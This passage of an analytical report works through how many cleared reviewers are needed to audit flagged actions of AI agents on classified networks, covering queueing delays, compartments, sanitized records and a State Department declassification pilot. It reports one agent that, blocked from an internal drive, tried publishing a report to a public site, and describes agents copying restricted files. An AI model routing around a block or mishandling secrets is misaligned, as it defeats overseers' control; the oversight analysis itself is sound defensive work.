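For ten reviewers who share one queue and are also busy 80% of the time, *A* is 8 and *C* falls to 41%. The average wait is 0.41 × 15 / (10 × 0.2), or about 3 minutes. A new flag is less likely to arrive when everyone is busy, and when it does, one of ten people will be free much sooner than one of two.

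| Arrangement of ten reviewers | Average wait if 80% busy | Average wait if 90% busy |
|---|---|---|
| One pool of ten | 3 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Five separate pairs | 27 minutes | 64 minutes |
| Ten separate individuals | 60 minutes | 135 minutes |

Waits grow very quickly as reviewers near full capacity. For a single server, Technion gives an average wait of 9 times the average service time at 90% busy and 19 times at 95%. With 15-minute audits, the wait at 95% is nearly five hours. An agency that wants every flag looked at promptly therefore has to leave its reviewers some time free. At 80% busy, the ten reviewers complete 128 audits a day instead of 160.

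How much the wait matters depends on whether the agent can keep working during it. If audits come after the action, waiting 27 minutes instead of 3 leaves compartmented messages in an open folder for 24 minutes longer, which is bad but may make little difference to the outcome. If the agent must stop until a reviewer approves the action, an agent that takes five actions a minute could have taken about 120 more in those 24 minutes.

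Actual waits would probably be longer than these. Flags arrive in clumps, since one malfunctioning agent can set off a dozen in a row. Audit lengths in the earlier mix of 5-minute, 15-minute and hour-long audits also vary slightly more than in an exponential distribution, which would add roughly a tenth to the waits.

### What compartments cost

The difference between 3 minutes and 27 is a reasonable illustration of how compartments affect a team. If each pair can open only its own compartment, nobody can help a pair that has fallen behind. Third Bit's *Pooled vs. Separate Queues* (2026) attributes the loss to idle time, because with separate lines one server can be free while customers wait in the other line, which never happens with a single line.

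The agency would need a third reviewer in each of the five compartments, 15 in total instead of ten, to bring every compartment's wait back to about 3 minutes.

That assumes flags are spread evenly across the compartments, and they rarely will be. Suppose there are 160 flags a day, exactly what ten reviewers can handle, but the five compartments produce 80, 40, 20, 10 and 10 of them. Each pair can do 32 audits. The first two pairs do 32 each and the others finish everything they have, for a total of

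32 + 32 + 20 + 10 + 10 = 104.

The other 56 flags, all from the two busiest compartments, go unexamined while three pairs have time to spare. The team has lost 35% of its audit budget, though its headcount is unchanged.

A team can recover most of the reviews it loses to compartment restrictions without admitting every reviewer to every compartment. If the four reviewers from the two least busy compartments are also admitted to the busiest one, they can review 44 of the 48 flags left over there. If the pair from the middle compartment are admitted to the second busiest, they can review the 8 left over in that one. These six admissions raise the number of flags reviewed from 104 to 156, but the officials in charge of those compartments might not agree to them.

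Compartments reduce throughput less when a team is badly overloaded. If every compartment has three times as many flags as its reviewers can handle, nobody is idle, and pooling reviewers wouldn't add any audits. But a reviewer in one compartment can still spend her afternoon on weak flags while much stronger ones lapse in another.

Pooling can also cause longer delays when audits vary widely in length. A five-minute permission check may wait behind several hour-long intelligence judgements, so a separate queue for simple checks could reduce the average wait even though it splits the team.

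### The continuous-vetting backlog

The government already has a system, continuous vetting, in which software flags things faster than qualified people can follow them up. Automated checks search records about people who hold clearances. GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2025) explains that when a check finds something such as criminal activity, the resulting alert prompts further investigation.

Between April and June 2026, the number of alert cases waiting for investigators to resolve an issue tripled, from 9,000 to 27,000, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics FY2026-Q3*. Over those 13 weeks, new cases outnumbered finished ones by an average of nearly 1,400 a week.

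DCSA, the agency that runs the investigations, apparently did not expect this. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics FY2026-Q2* recorded a target of cutting DCSA's open investigations from about 101,000 to about 80,000 by the end of September. Instead, the total rose by about half in one quarter, to 152,000. The extra alert cases account for roughly a third of that increase.

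Overbaugh told Congress that DCSA carried out 7,600 focused investigations of specific issues in fiscal 2025. If the alert cases are the same kind of work, 27,000 of them would take about three and a half years at that pace. DCSA has presumably assigned more people to them since, so this estimate is more useful as a measure of how much demand rose than as a forecast.

Alerts are not especially frequent, but so many people are enrolled that the total is large. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report FY2025 Quarter 4 / FY2026 Quarter 1* gives about 1.13 new actionable alerts per quarter for every hundred people enrolled, similar to the 1% flag rate in the ten-reviewer example. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that 948,000 contractor employees make up about a quarter of the people enrolled, which implies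 a total enrollment of about 3.8 million and about 43,000 new actionable alerts per quarter.

Sorting alerts takes time even when most are minor. Jamison also reports that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) handled more than 500,000 alerts in its latest quarter, or about 5,500 a day, and took an average of 13 days to review each one. DHS classed 92% of its alerts as low risk, 6% as medium and 2% as high. Little's formula, from queueing theory, gives the average number of items in a system as the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each item spends there. If the 13 days run from the alert to the decision, DHS has an average of more than 71,000 alerts open at once (5,500 × 13). About 1,400 of those would be high risk, if high-risk alerts take as long as the rest.

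DCSA estimates that continuous vetting finds problem behavior three years earlier than the old periodic reinvestigations did for high-risk positions, and seven years earlier for moderate-risk ones. But the software made issues easy to raise without doing much to reduce the work of resolving them. In GAO's survey of 45 agencies, 41 found it at least somewhat challenging to secure enough resources for the wider vetting reforms.

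The comparison with AI audits is imperfect. A vetting case can involve interviews and records requests over many weeks, while most audits should take minutes. DCSA also can't let an alert about a cleared person lapse, whereas an agency might let a weak flag on a file copy go. The council describes an influx of alerts, but a backlog also grows when investigators slow down, and the published totals don't show how much each contributed. Still, an agency that switches on a monitor for its AI agents should expect the same pattern, especially since the number of agents can grow much faster than the number of cleared employees.

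### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time in the ten-reviewer example, keeping the others fixed, and shows the resulting chance of catching a single harmful action. That chance is 23% with the original inputs.

| Input | Starting value | Worse value | Chance of catching | Better value | Chance of catching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions a day | 50,000 | 500,000 | 2% | 4,000 | 72% |
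| Minutes per audit | 15 | 60 | 6% | 5 | 69% |
| Share of actions flagged | 1% | 3% | 8% | 0.3% | 72% |
| Reviewers on duty | 10 | 5 | 12% | 20 | 46% |
| Harmful actions that the monitor flags | 90% | 50% | 13% | 99% | 25% |
| Catch rate | 80% | 50% | 14% | 95% | 27% |
| Productive hours | 4 | 3 | 17% | 5 | 29% |

As long as there are more flags than the team can audit, the result is a simple product of these inputs, so a 10% improvement in any of them has about the same effect. But some inputs can plausibly change much more than others. The number of actions can vary by a factor of a hundred or more and audit times by a factor of twelve, while the catch rate can rise by at most a quarter, from 80% to 100%.

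An agency with too few reviewers therefore gains most from reducing the number of flags or the time it takes to review each one. Making good reviewers slightly better adds little until they have time to audit most of what the monitor flags. At that point the 72% ceiling applies, and only a better monitor or better judgement can raise it.

Some of these inputs also depend on each other. Suppose the agency raises the monitor's threshold until it flags 160 actions a day instead of 500, and the share of harmful actions it flags falls from 90% to 70%. The team can now audit every flag, so the chance of catching a harmful action is 0.70 × 1 × 0.80 = 56%, more than double the starting figure. The higher threshold catches more harmful actions as long as the monitor still flags more than about 29% of them, because that is the share that was both flagged and audited before (0.90 × 0.32 = 0.29). Auditing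 only the 160 highest-scored of the 500 flags gives the same result and keeps a record of the others.

Raising the threshold only works if the monitor tends to score harmful actions higher than the other actions it flags. Otherwise, it is the same as picking flags at random. A kind of harm that always scores below the threshold would never reach a person, as in the last column of the repetition table.

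Speed and accuracy are similarly linked. With five-minute audits, the team could examine 480 of the 500 flags. Even if working faster cut the catch rate from 80% to 50%, the chance of catching a harmful action would be 0.90 × 0.96 × 0.50 = 43%.

The 50% average makes quick audits look more effective than they are. Five minutes is enough for a simple permission check but not for a case like the shipyard copy. The 50% would probably include nearly all the simple cases and almost none of the hard ones, so an agent doing harm that takes longer to identify could continue indefinitely. A better use of the same hours would be to look briefly at every flag and set the hard ones aside for longer audits.

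### Leave, nights and weekends

All of these figures count people on duty. Suppose each reviewer works 220 days a year, which is 260 weekdays less 40 for leave, public holidays, sickness and training. To keep one person on duty every weekday, an agency needs 260 / 220, or about 1.2 people on staff. The first example, with 32 reviewers on duty, therefore needs a staff of 38.

Round-the-clock cover requires many more staff. Three shifts a day for 365 days make 1,095 shifts a year. At 220 shifts per person per year, an agency needs about five people on staff to keep one on duty at all times, and that person audits for only half of each eight-hour shift.

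The minimum applies to each compartment separately. An agency whose AI agents work overnight in ten compartments would need about 50 staff, however few flags there were, unless some staff had access to several compartments. Many agencies will find it more sensible to stop the agents overnight or limit them to work that can wait for review in the morning.

For larger teams, the total number of flags matters more than the number of shifts. A reviewer who completes 16 audits a day, 220 days a year, completes 3,520 a year, or an average of 9.6 per calendar day.

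### Rates for three deployments

The table applies this to the three deployment sizes from the earlier estimate, using the same flag rate of 0.75% and assuming agents run at the same pace every day of the year. The small office has the five people it needs for round-the-clock cover. The medium headquarters has the 100 reviewers it started with in the hiring example, and the large deployment has all 3,000 full-time reviewers in the high estimate for the whole US government.

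| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions a day | 4,000 | 500,000 | 50 million |
| Flagged actions a day | 30 | 3,750 | 375,000 |
| Reviewers on staff | 5 | 100 | 3,000 |
| Audits a day | 30 | 964 | 28,900 |
| Share of flags audited | 100% | 26% | 8% |
| Audit rate | 0.75% | 0.19% | 0.06% |
| Chance of catching one harmful action | 72% | 19% | 6% |
| Staff needed to audit every flag | 5 | 389 | 38,900 |

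The small office's five reviewers could do 48 audits a day and have only 30 flags to review, so they could spend the remaining time on actions the monitor didn't flag. But this requires all five to have access to every compartment the agents use.

The original office in the shipyard case has three reviewers and works only on weekdays. Only one of the three is admitted to the compartment, which accounts for two-thirds of the office's flags, or 20 a day. She can review 16 of them on a day when she is at work. On her 40 days off, nobody can review any of them, even the most alarming. Over a year, about a third of the compartment's flags would lapse.

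The medium headquarters can audit about a quarter of its flags. To audit all of them, it would need 389 reviewers, well above the 267 at which its team stopped growing in the hiring example. If the agents ran only on weekdays, it would need about 277, still slightly above that limit. A team of 100 would be enough if the monitor flagged about one action in 520 instead of one in 133, provided it still picked out harmful actions well enough.

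Hiring could not plausibly supply enough reviewers for the large deployment, which would need 13 times the most optimistic estimate of the government's entire supply. If the government had 16 full-time reviewers, the low estimate, they could audit about three in every million actions.

These rates also hold only while the volume stays the same. If agent use doubles and the team doesn't grow, the medium headquarters audits 13% of its flags instead of 26%, and its chance of catching a single harmful action falls to about 9%.

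## Can less-cleared reviewers audit sanitized records?

In the shipyard case, the analyst two desks away could judge the agent's copying if she were allowed to see the files. A sanitized record describes a flagged action with sensitive content removed or replaced, and it might let her help without being admitted to the compartment. She would probably notice that files had gone into the wrong folder, but she could seldom tell whether the agent had needed them. Someone with full access also has to prepare each record, which can take longer than the audit itself when the flag is simple.

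### Tearlines and redaction

Intelligence agencies already write some reports in two versions, one for people with full access and one for a wider readership. The second version is called a tearline, after the line where a reader could tear the page and pass on the less sensitive part. According to ODNI's September 2012 directive *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a tearline gives the substance of a more highly classified report without identifying sensitive sources, methods or operational details. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* still lists the directive.

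A tearline for the first two intercepted messages might read "Radio sets for two submarines reached the shipyard in March". From this, a reviewer could learn why the agent wanted the messages without learning that anyone had intercepted them. But under the directive, agencies may omit several kinds of information from a tearline, including SCI, so the agency that holds the messages could decline to describe them at all.

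The agency that produced a report also controls the wording of its tearline. A requester can propose text, but ODNI requires the originating agency to approve it. That agency generally has seven days to answer a routine request and 24 hours or less to answer an urgent one, which must involve an imminent threat to Americans or the United States. It must give a reason for refusing, and the requester can appeal to the head of the agency. If the agencies still disagree, their heads can take the dispute to the Director of National Intelligence.

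This works for an occasional report, but the shipyard office has about 20 flags a day from one compartment, and a misplaced message could sit in an open folder for a week while the originator considered the wording. An agency would need originators to approve a standard form in advance, with fixed fields such as the number of files and who can open the destination folder. The directive doesn't describe this, though it doesn't seem to prohibit it.

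Redaction is simpler because the editor covers parts of an existing document instead of writing a new one. However, the surrounding text and the length of a gap can still reveal what was covered. If a log entry shows that the agent searched for a ship "at the port of" followed by a short black bar, a reader who knows the region may quickly guess the name.

### Downgrading and moving records between networks

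Downgrading lowers the classification level of the information itself. When officials review Top Secret material for declassification and decide it must stay classified, a State Department regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile requires them to consider whether a lower level would be enough.

The reviewer in the shipyard case couldn't downgrade the messages herself. Chan Robles' *32 C.F.R. Part 2001* (2003), a superseded edition of the federal rules, gives authority over classified information to the official who first classified it, that official's successor, a supervisor of either, or the agency's senior official for classification. The current executive order has a similar list.

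Sanitizing avoids this problem if the new record contains none of the protected information. The person who writes it marks it according to what remains, using the agency's classification guides, which specify what is secret and at what level. Under ODNI's *ICD 710*, originators are to use the lowest appropriate classification and the least restrictive controls, so an agency has some support for marking a well-sanitized record low. A cautious editor may still copy the original markings, which would keep the record from less-cleared reviewers.

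If the less-cleared reviewer works on the Secret network, the record also has to leave the Top Secret one. Agencies transfer files between the networks through controlled connections that inspect them first. ODNI calls for machine-readable markings so that software can handle some of the sharing. But a paper by Richard Shultz and Gen. Richard Clarke, then head of US Special Operations Command, found that every step of the data handling it examined needed a person, according to Defense Daily's *Integrating Data Across Classification Levels A Challenge For AI*. The paper is several years old, and the process may be faster now.

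Sanitized records are easiest to use among people with the same level of clearance. An analyst who lacks only access to the compartment already works on the Top Secret network, so she can review the records there without extra steps.

### How harmless pieces reveal a secret

Sanitized records that are safe individually can reveal a secret when combined, as the two freight records did in the shipyard case. Suppose each record shows only how many restricted files an agent opened. A reviewer who sees these records for a year might notice that one office's numbers jump a few days before every military operation. She could then predict the next operation, even though no record mentioned one.

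Whoever prepares a sanitized record has to do much of the work of checking whether unclassified items are classified in combination. According to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, that decision must be based on existing classification guidance. With a good guide, the preparer can look for combinations that somebody has already thought of, but probably nobody has written guidance on what a year of AI audit records would reveal.

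Spreading the records among many reviewers would make such patterns harder to notice, but it would also make it harder to spot an agent that misuses the same source every week.

Readers can also use their own knowledge to work out what an editor removed, and the people best able to judge a sanitized record are often the best at this. For example, if an analyst knows that her colleague is working on a particular shipyard, a record described as "intercepted message about the yard's radio sets" reveals to her exactly what the compartment is meant to hide.

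### The shipyard copy in three versions

An editor could sanitize the agent's copy of the fourteen files in at least three ways.

The first way to sanitize a record is to black out the content. The reviewer sees the agent's commands but not the search terms, the file titles or the text of the three messages. If the editor leaves the access markings and the folder's permission list visible, the reviewer can tell that the agent put three restricted files where four people who weren't authorized to see them could open them, but not what the files were for.

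The second is to replace names with consistent stand-ins, so that the shipyard is "Site 1" everywhere and the radio is "Equipment 1". In the sanitized record, the analyst asks how fast Site 1 is building vessels. Messages A and B mention deliveries of Equipment 1 to Site 1, while Message C describes a fault in Equipment 1 and never mentions Site 1. A careful reviewer might correctly suspect that the agent didn't need Message C. But she couldn't tell whether deliveries of Equipment 1 indicate how many vessels are nearly finished, because that depends on what the equipment is.

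Using the same stand-ins in every record makes this version useful but also risky. If "Site 1" always means the same yard, a reader can see that an agent keeps returning there without a reason, but she can also collect facts about the yard until its identity becomes obvious. If the editor changes the stand-ins for each record, she can do neither.

The third version keeps only the pattern of actions: permissions used, volume, sequence and destination. It might show that an agent with access to one compartment ran 25 searches, opened 60 files, copied 14 of them (including three restricted files) to a folder that nine people can open, and sent nothing off the network. Software could produce most of this record from the logs.

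The table assumes that the editor keeps the access markings and permission lists in all three versions.

| What the agent did | Content blacked out | Consistent stand-ins | Pattern only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put restricted files in a folder open to people without access | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Copied far more files than similar tasks need | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Deleted its search log or changed a folder's permissions | Visible | Visible | Visible |
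| Returned to the same subject in many unrelated tasks | Hidden | Visible | Hidden |
| Copied a message that the report didn't need | Hidden | Sometimes visible | Hidden |
| Combined two freight records that together reveal a schedule | Hidden | Sometimes visible | Hidden |
| Misstated in its draft what a message meant | Hidden | Mostly hidden | Hidden |

A reviewer who saw only the pattern could have found, as the original reviewer did, that the messages didn't belong in that folder. But she would not have found that only the third message was unnecessary, and she might have suspected the agent of taking all three without a reason.

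Adding a statement of purpose to the sanitized record would help. The government must write a fact-based justification for each phone number or email address it targets for surveillance under Section 702 (ODNI, 2026), and a Justice Department team reviews every NSA targeting decision. An editor could similarly add "contains delivery dates for equipment that builders install late in construction" to the sanitized record. But only someone who understands submarines could write that sentence, and by then she would have done much of the audit. If the agent wrote it, the reviewer would be relying on the agent's own account of what it did. The sentence might also be classified.

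### When sanitizing saves cleared time

Suppose sanitizing a flagged action takes *s* minutes of a fully cleared expert's time, and a full audit takes *r* minutes. A less-cleared reviewer examines the sanitized record and returns a share *e* of the cases because she can't decide them. The average cost in cleared time is then *s* + *e* × *r*, and sanitizing saves time only if

*s* + *e* × *r* < *r*.

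If an audit takes 15 minutes, sanitizing takes 5, and a fifth of cases are returned, the expert spends an average of 5 + 0.2 × 15 = 8 minutes per case, saving 7. If sanitizing takes 10 minutes and 40% of cases are returned, she spends an average of 10 + 0.4 × 15 = 16 minutes, one more than if she did every audit herself.

Sanitizing records saves time only if the share of cases returned, *e*, is less than 1 − *s*/*r*, where *s* is the sanitizing time per case and *r* is the audit time. If sanitizing takes 5 minutes and an audit takes 15, the method saves time as long as fewer than two-thirds of the cases come back. If sanitizing takes 10 minutes, the limit falls to one-third.

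The next table applies the test to the three kinds of audit from the earlier time estimates. The sanitizing times and return rates are assumptions. The last column shows the results if a cleared non-expert does the sanitizing, so the expert sees only the returned cases.

| Full audit | Sanitizing | Share returned | Expert time if the expert sanitizes | Expert time if someone else does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
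| 5 min | 5 min | 10% | 5.5 min | 0.5 min |
| 15 min | 5 min | 20% | 8 min | 3 min |
| 15 min | 10 min | 40% | 16 min | 6 min |
| 60 min | 20 min | 40% | 44 min | 24 min |
| 60 min | 20 min | 80% | 68 min | 48 min |

There is more time to save on long audits, but their return rate is probably closer to 80% than to 40%. They take an hour mainly because they depend on what the documents mean, and the editor has removed much of that meaning.

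Five minutes is also optimistic for an expert who sanitizes by hand. In the earlier breakdown of a 15-minute audit, opening the record and reconstructing the task alone took five minutes. An expert has to do at least that much before she knows which details to hide. Often she could decide the case herself about as quickly as she could prepare it for someone else.

### Giving the sanitizing to a non-expert

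The security officer in the shipyard case has the clearance and admission to the compartment, but can't judge an agent's work. The officer could still sanitize the records of that work for less-cleared reviewers, and any case those reviewers settled would reduce the time needed from experts.

Sanitized records could make a real difference in the shipyard office. Only one expert can open the compartment's 20 daily flags. At 15 minutes each, they take five hours, and she has four. Suppose the officer sanitizes all 20, at 10 minutes each, in a little over three hours. The other two reviewers can complete 32 audits a day and have only 10 flags of their own, so they have time for all 20. If they return eight to the expert, she needs two hours. On her days off, they could still review the 12 that don't need her.

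The total cleared work rises from 300 minutes to 320, with 200 for the officer and 120 for the expert. The arrangement therefore helps only if officers are easier to find than experts. They often will be, but each officer still needs admission to the compartment and a seat in the secure room.

An officer may also make mistakes that nobody notices. An officer who doesn't know how agents behave might black out an odd-looking command because it contains a file name, when that command was the evidence that the agent had changed a folder's permissions. One who doesn't know shipbuilding might leave both freight records in. An agency could reduce the first problem by having software fill in the pattern-only form, so the officer only has to check what it reveals.

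### How much harm the reviewers would miss

Saving time helps only if the team spends it on audits that find problems. In the earlier example, ten reviewers have 40 hours of auditing time, and their agents produce 500 flags a day. The reviewers can complete 160 full audits in that time, but they could cover 300 flags if each took 8 minutes of cleared time.

Suppose the less-cleared reviewers recognize 80% of the harm that is visible in a sanitized record. They can't see harm that depends on meaning, so they return those cases only as often as any other, a fifth of the time. The experts then recognize 80% of what they see. As before, the monitor flags 90% of harmful actions. The chance of catching one harmful action becomes:

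| Kind of harm | 160 full audits | 300 sanitized audits |
|---|---|---|
| Visible in the sanitized record | 23% | 43% |
| Depends on meaning or purpose | 23% | 9% |
| A mix of 60% visible and 40% not | 23% | 29% |

The team would catch more harmful actions overall, but fewer than half as many of those that depend on meaning. If less than about 42% of harmful actions were visible in sanitized records, the team would catch fewer overall. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the visible share for agents on classified networks. The team would also need about 19 less-cleared reviewers on duty to do the 300 audits if each audit took 15 minutes.

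An agency can handle flags differently depending on why the monitor raised them. If the monitor flagged an action because of where the files went, a sanitized record is probably enough. If it flagged an action because the files look out of place in the task, as it partly did in the shipyard case, an expert should see the full record from the start.

### The State Department's test on diplomatic cables

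The best evidence on software that decides what is safe to release comes from the State Department. The department must review classified cables, the messages between Washington and its posts abroad, before they are automatically declassified at 25 years old. Between October 2022 and January 2023, it tested whether a machine-learning model could decide which cables were safe to release.

The department trained the model on people's decisions about cables from 1995 and 1996, as program chief Jeffery Charlston explained in an article for the American Historical Association (2023). It then compared the model's decisions on 78,023 cables from 1997 with those of human reviewers. The model scored each cable from 0 to 1. A score below 0.01 meant "declassify" and one above 0.90 meant "keep classified". Everything in between went to a person. The State Department's *Piloting Machine Learning for Freedom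 of Information Act (FOIA) Requests* (2023) gives these results:

| Model's decision | Cables | Disagreed with human reviewers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declassify | 48,707 | 346 | 0.71% |
| Keep classified | 883 | 164 | 18.57% |
| Left to a person | 28,433 | – | – |

The model made decisions on almost 64% of the cables and got about 1% of those wrong. That error rate is less impressive because only 3.47% of all the cables, about 2,700, needed protection, so a program that declassified everything would have been right 96.53% of the time. The model would have released 346 of the cables that needed protection, or about one in eight.

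The model would have released about 13% of the cables that needed protection and withheld about 0.2% of those that didn't. The first figure matters more for sanitizing compartmented records. Charlston nonetheless describes the model as overprotective by design, because a much larger share of its "keep classified" decisions than of its "declassify" decisions were wrong.

Some of these mistakes may not have been the model's. Eric Stein, a State Department official quoted by ExecutiveGov, said some disagreements in the pilot came from poor data rather than review decisions. Human reviewers are also inconsistent, so the model may occasionally have been right when they were wrong. The department could also have set a stricter threshold, but people would then have had to review more cables.

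### The first live review

The department used the model on 121,536 cables from 1998. *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests* (Stehle, Gersch and colleagues, 2024) describes two rounds of human checks. In the first, people agreed with 99.9% of a random sample of 1,587 "declassify" decisions and 86.9% of the 1,427 "keep classified" decisions.

The team then retrained the model, which cut the share of cables it left to people from 39% to 8%. In the second round of checks, reviewers agreed with 99.5% of 2,037 "declassify" decisions but only 58.1% of 405 "keep classified" decisions, where the team had expected about 85%. Agreement was low because the reviewers had misread the declassification guidance. An agency that checks an AI sanitizer against human judgement could easily run into the same problem and might retrain good software to copy a mistake.

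People read about 20% of the cables, and the department estimates that it saved over 80% of the time a full review would have taken. The remaining risk is hard to measure. If people would disagree with 0.5% of the "declassify" decisions after retraining, that would be roughly 550 cables, compared with the roughly 2,400 the department kept classified. But the 0.5% figure is based on about ten disagreements, and some of those could have come from the misread guidance.

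By June 2024 the model had reviewed 450,000 cables, according to the State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024). People still handled the uncertain cases, checked the quality of the others and watched for new topics that the model hadn't learned. Timothy Kootz, a department official, said in Federal News Network's *Agencies look to AI, automation amid growth in digital records* (2026) that the tools were faster and more consistent than a human team, and that the cable workload would grow fivefold. He was speaking on a panel sponsored by a company that sells such software, and a consistent tool can still be inaccurate.

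Auditing an agent would be harder for the software than reviewing cables. Cables have a uniform format, and the department had years of past decisions to train the model on. The pilot left out Top Secret records. The model also made one decision per cable, whereas a sanitizer has to find each sensitive detail within a record. According to Charlston, the model had trouble with information from other agencies, and the three intercepted messages in the shipyard case could well come from another agency.

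### Other automated tools

*Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification* (Gelbard and Hamilton, September 2025) reports worse results from a harder test. Gelbard and Hamilton trained language models to assign classification levels to declassified government documents, and their best approach identified just over 70% of the Top Secret ones. They warn that the dataset was small and that the human labels were uncertain. Errors in the scanned text probably also lowered accuracy, and newer models might do better.

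Software can also learn which topics tend to be classified. Souza, Coelho and colleagues (2016) studied nearly a million cables from the 1970s and found that those about international negotiations, military operations and high-level communications were more likely to be classified. That helps to sort documents, but software can't tell from the topic alone that a routine message about a radio is secret because of how somebody obtained it.

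The work closest to sanitizing AI records may be at the Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security. In May 2025, the lab briefed the Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the president, on tests of AI with real data. The lab hopes to use the results in foreign disclosure, the process of deciding what another government may see. The board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) also mentions demonstrations of several CIA tools, but gives no error rates for the lab's tests or the CIA tools.

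A sanitizer would apply the rules in classification guides, which the Air Force's Battering Ram program digitizes, according to AFCEA's *Call To Revolutionize the Document Classification Process*. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, an advocacy group, says the program is eventually meant to make "classification decisions on its own". Long before then, searchable guides would help human editors sanitize records.

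Officials have already accepted less human reading in at least one prominent case. In 2025, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard said AI had helped release the Kennedy assassination files much faster than having people look at every page, CIO Dive reported. She was talking about speed, which is little guide to how many mistakes the release contained.

### Who checks an AI sanitizer?

If software sanitizes the records, a person with full access still has to check the results. Checking every record for five minutes takes as long as the faster manual sanitizing in the time test, so large time savings are possible only if that person checks just a sample.

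Even a low error rate can expose many records when each contains several secrets. Suppose a record has eight sensitive details and the software independently misses one detail in eight, as the cable model did with whole cables. The chance that it misses at least one is 1 − (7/8)⁸, or about 66%. If it misses only one detail in 100, about 8% of such records will still expose at least one.

A sample can show whether the software is good enough, but checking a strict standard takes many hours. If reviewers read 300 randomly chosen records and find no leaks, they can be about 95% confident that the true leak rate is below 1%. At five minutes each, that takes 25 hours. A rate just below 1% would still allow up to three leaks a day in the ten-reviewer example. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would require reading about 3,000 records without finding a leak, which takes 250 hours. Reviewers would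 have to repeat the test whenever the software or the agents' work changed much.

As the software improves and leaks become rarer, the prevalence effect will make checkers more likely to miss those that remain. Planting records with known leaks would help measure how often this happens.

Sanitizing software can remove evidence of harm as well as leak secrets. An agency could test for this by giving the full version of a flagged action to one reviewer and the sanitized version to another, then comparing their verdicts. The test needs examples of harmful actions, and each comparison requires a full audit, but it would replace the assumed catch rates with measured ones. A different model from the one that runs the agent would be a sensible choice for the sanitizer, since the same model might overlook the same problem twice. The sanitizer also reads compartmented files and writes to a place with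 wider access, so a monitor should watch its actions as well.

### Is it worth doing?

The strongest reason to use sanitized records is that, without them, no one sees most flags in an overloaded deployment. A reviewer who sees only that an agent put restricted files in an open folder is much better than no reviewer. A leak to her is also less dangerous than a public leak, since she has a clearance and has signed a nondisclosure agreement.

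Critics can reasonably object that compartments exist because a clearance alone isn't enough to justify access, and that a daily stream of records about a compartment's use weakens it even if no single record does. Originators may refuse to approve the form for that reason. A foreign intelligence service that recruited one less-cleared reviewer could learn a lot from the patterns in a year of records.

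Pattern-only records seem worth trying where software can fill in the form, the originators have approved the form, and the reviewers already hold the same level of clearance. Sanitizing the text of intelligence documents by hand usually isn't worth trying, because it takes too much expert time and removes what the reviewer needs. Stand-ins for real names are harder to judge. They preserve more of the meaning than the other two, but an agency would have to test how often its own analysts could guess the names.

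An agency that adopts the method should report sanitized audits separately from full ones. In the ten-reviewer example, the share of actions that reviewers examine would rise from 0.32% to 0.6%, while the chance of catching an agent that copies secrets it doesn't need would fall from 23% to 9%.

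## What else can stretch a small team of cleared reviewers?

In the ten-reviewer example, auditing all 500 of the day's flagged actions would take 125 hours, but the team has only 40. If it is accurate enough, AI software that reads the flagged actions first could bring the work under 40 hours without any other measure. Narrower permissions would save less time but carry fewer risks. Several other measures save little or no time, and help mainly by directing reviewers to the actions where a mistake would do the most harm.

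### Narrower permissions

Reviewers don't have to audit actions that the agent can't take. In the shipyard case, the agent's account could copy compartmented messages into a folder that four people outside the compartment could open. One rule would have blocked the copy: no file may go into a folder that is open to anyone who couldn't open the original. Software can check this by comparing two lists of names, though this wouldn't show whether the report needed the third message.

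Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, writes that its automated reviewer needs to check only a small share of agent actions because lists of permitted commands and isolated test environments already cover many of the rest, but it doesn't give a figure. Suppose better rules on a classified network prevent 30% of the 500 flagged actions. Auditing the remaining 350 would take 87.5 hours. Analysts will also ask for exceptions, and reviewing ten requests a day at 15 minutes each would bring the total to 90 hours.

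People tend to loosen rules that slow them down when they can. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June, 49.5% of active command-line users of its coding agent had written rules letting it run certain commands without asking. Nearly all of those users had rules broad enough to allow almost anything. An agency should therefore not let the analysts who use an agent write its permission rules.

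A blocked agent may also look for another way to finish. After an agent at Anthropic failed to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, but an automated check stopped it. An agent on a classified network couldn't reach a public site, but it could try many other shared folders. The monitor should probably give extra weight to what an agent does just after it is blocked.

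The closest military precedent is DoD's weapons directive, which requires an autonomous weapon to complete its engagement within a set time and area. If it can't, it must stop or get further operator input.

### Approval before and review after

An agency could require a person's approval only for actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls, roughly equivalent to actions, and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, 50,000 actions a day would require 400 approvals, which would take 100 hours at 15 minutes each. The share on a classified network could be very different, since almost half of Anthropic's sample was software engineering and an AI model judged which calls were irreversible.

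Secrecy also changes which actions are irreversible. Although an agency can restore a deleted file from a backup, it can't make someone forget an intercepted message they have read. The shipyard copy could be undone only until one of the four people opened the folder.

Requiring approval only for actions that are both irreversible and flagged would be more practical. If 50 of the 500 actions flagged each day are irreversible, approving or refusing them takes 12.5 hours, which leaves the team 27.5 hours to audit 110 of the other 450. At the earlier rates for the monitor and the reviewers, the team would catch 72% of irreversible harmful actions and 18% of other harmful actions, instead of 23% of both. This saves no time, and a reviewer has to be on duty whenever these agents run, because an agent that needs approval stops until a reviewer answers.

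Approving plans may work better than approving single steps. Users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to take individual actions. Many of those rejections must be about taste rather than safety. Still, the analyst who assigned the shipyard task could read a plan in a few minutes without using any of the reviewers' time.

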